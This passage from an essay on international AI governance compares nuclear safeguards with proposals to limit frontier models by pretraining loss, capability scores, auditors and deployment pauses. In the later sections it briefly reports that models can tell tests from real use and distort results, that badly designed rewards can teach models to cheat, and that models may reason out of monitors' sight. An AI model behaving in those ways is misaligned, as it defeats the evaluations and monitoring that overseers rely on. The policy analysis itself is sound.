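Sceptics of the nuclear model mostly object to relying on it too heavily. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) treats the IAEA as a useful example with serious limitations. One is that the nuclear system took decades to build and still has gaps, while AI is advancing much faster. The paper cites Haydn Belfield's concession that comparable institutions for AI could also take "years or decades". Baker's history shows how slowly the nuclear system developed. States began to apply comprehensive safeguards in the early 1970s but did not widen inspectors' powers to look for secret plants until the late 1990s, after Iraq had come close to a bomb. Even with the wider powers, the IAEA was still evaluating 60 of the 132 states concerned in 2021.

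*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) discusses enforcement, which becomes difficult when relations between states are tense. Iran's exclusion of inspectors from its bombed sites is a recent example. The paper also notes that the Non-Proliferation Treaty was a bargain, in which states that gave up nuclear weapons were promised access to peaceful nuclear technology and progress towards disarmament by the nuclear powers. An AI treaty that offered only inspections would lack that incentive. Advocates of an international AI agency partly address this by proposing that it also share access and benefits.

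*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* also discusses other models of regulation. The organisation that enforces the chemical weapons ban controls the ingredients of weapons, much as an AI agency might control chips. Regulated payments have to pass through banks, just as many AI developers have to rent computing from a cloud company. The bank model could help detect customers who break the rules, but it would be much less useful if the cloud company or its government broke them, which is the possibility that IAEA safeguards exist to address.

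A more basic objection is that inspectors might be measuring the wrong thing. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (January 2025), Caputo argued that laws on advanced AI mostly assume that progress comes from scaling up pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. He saw signs that this approach was stalling and that companies were getting better results by letting models reason for longer when they answer. Progress from pretraining has since sped up again, but his warning that capability can also come from other sources has held up well.

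### Limiting the model instead of the chips

An agreement could avoid some of these problems by measuring the finished model. OpenAI's chief scientist made the best-known proposal of this kind on 22 November 2026. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that AI developers should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it has not seen:

log-perplexity = −average of ln(probability the model gave to each correct token)

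Log-perplexity is the same quantity as pretraining loss, and lower is better. Developers measure it before reinforcement learning begins. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2 and a log-perplexity of 0.69. OpenAI's newest public model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 0.761 on text from the company's codebase, and an unreleased model scored 0.732.

*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a passage in which Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" between about 0.68 and 0.70. He wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and to cross each one only when they can monitor AI behaviour well enough. One milestone might be a successor to today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning.

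There may not be much time to agree on the first limit. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for the evaluation organisation METR, found that OpenAI's log-perplexity had fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, seven times faster than before. At that rate, it would fall from 0.732 to 0.70 in about two and a half months. The trend covers less than a year and OpenAI's test set is small, so this estimate could easily be wrong.

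Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, took up the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, proposing that developers show they have adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Their proposal has the equivalent of a nuclear unit of measurement, but not yet of a significant quantity or an inspectorate.

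Perplexity also has problems as a unit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomes the data but objects that perplexity covers only pretraining and that scores from different developers aren't comparable. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word, which lowers their perplexity per token without making them better at prediction. Developers could correct for this by measuring loss per character on a shared text, but they would have to keep that text out of everyone's training data.

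Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied on 4 December. He published Anthropic's own loss figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but argued that it makes a poor limit. His clearest evidence comes from older OpenAI models, which Anthropic scored on its version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combination of many benchmarks:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
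|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Reinforcement learning accounts for the difference in capability. Burnup has a similar weakness, since it predicts the plutonium mixture well only within one type of reactor.

Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could make its model's loss look worse at almost no cost, because customers don't pay for a low loss. A reactor operator can't do the same with the caesium in a fuel assembly. He argues that making a capability score look worse would mean selling a worse product or lying to auditors. However, capability tests can also be distorted, since models are increasingly able to distinguish tests from ordinary use.

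He also fears that a cap on pretraining would push developers towards smaller models with much heavier reinforcement learning, in which one badly designed reward can teach a model to cheat. Among four recent Claude models that went through the same later training, misaligned behaviour fell from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest on Anthropic's scale, according to 机器之心. Kaplan calls this result preliminary, partly because the largest model was also the most aware of being tested. OpenAI, by contrast, worries that stronger pretraining lets a model do more reasoning without writing it down, so monitors can't read it. Kaplan accepts that this happens, but thinks monitors can improve along with the models.

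He would keep loss as an early warning and add capability scores, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he also wants outside auditors inside the companies, with access to unreleased models. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to such auditors. But auditors can only test models they know about, so measuring the product doesn't remove the need to look for undeclared training.

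Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested that developers wait a set number of days before using a powerful new model for AI research. The wait would artificially create a delay like the one reprocessing imposes on a state with spent fuel, and would give auditors time to test the model. Someone would have to verify the pause by checking that none of the developer's chips were already running the model for its researchers.
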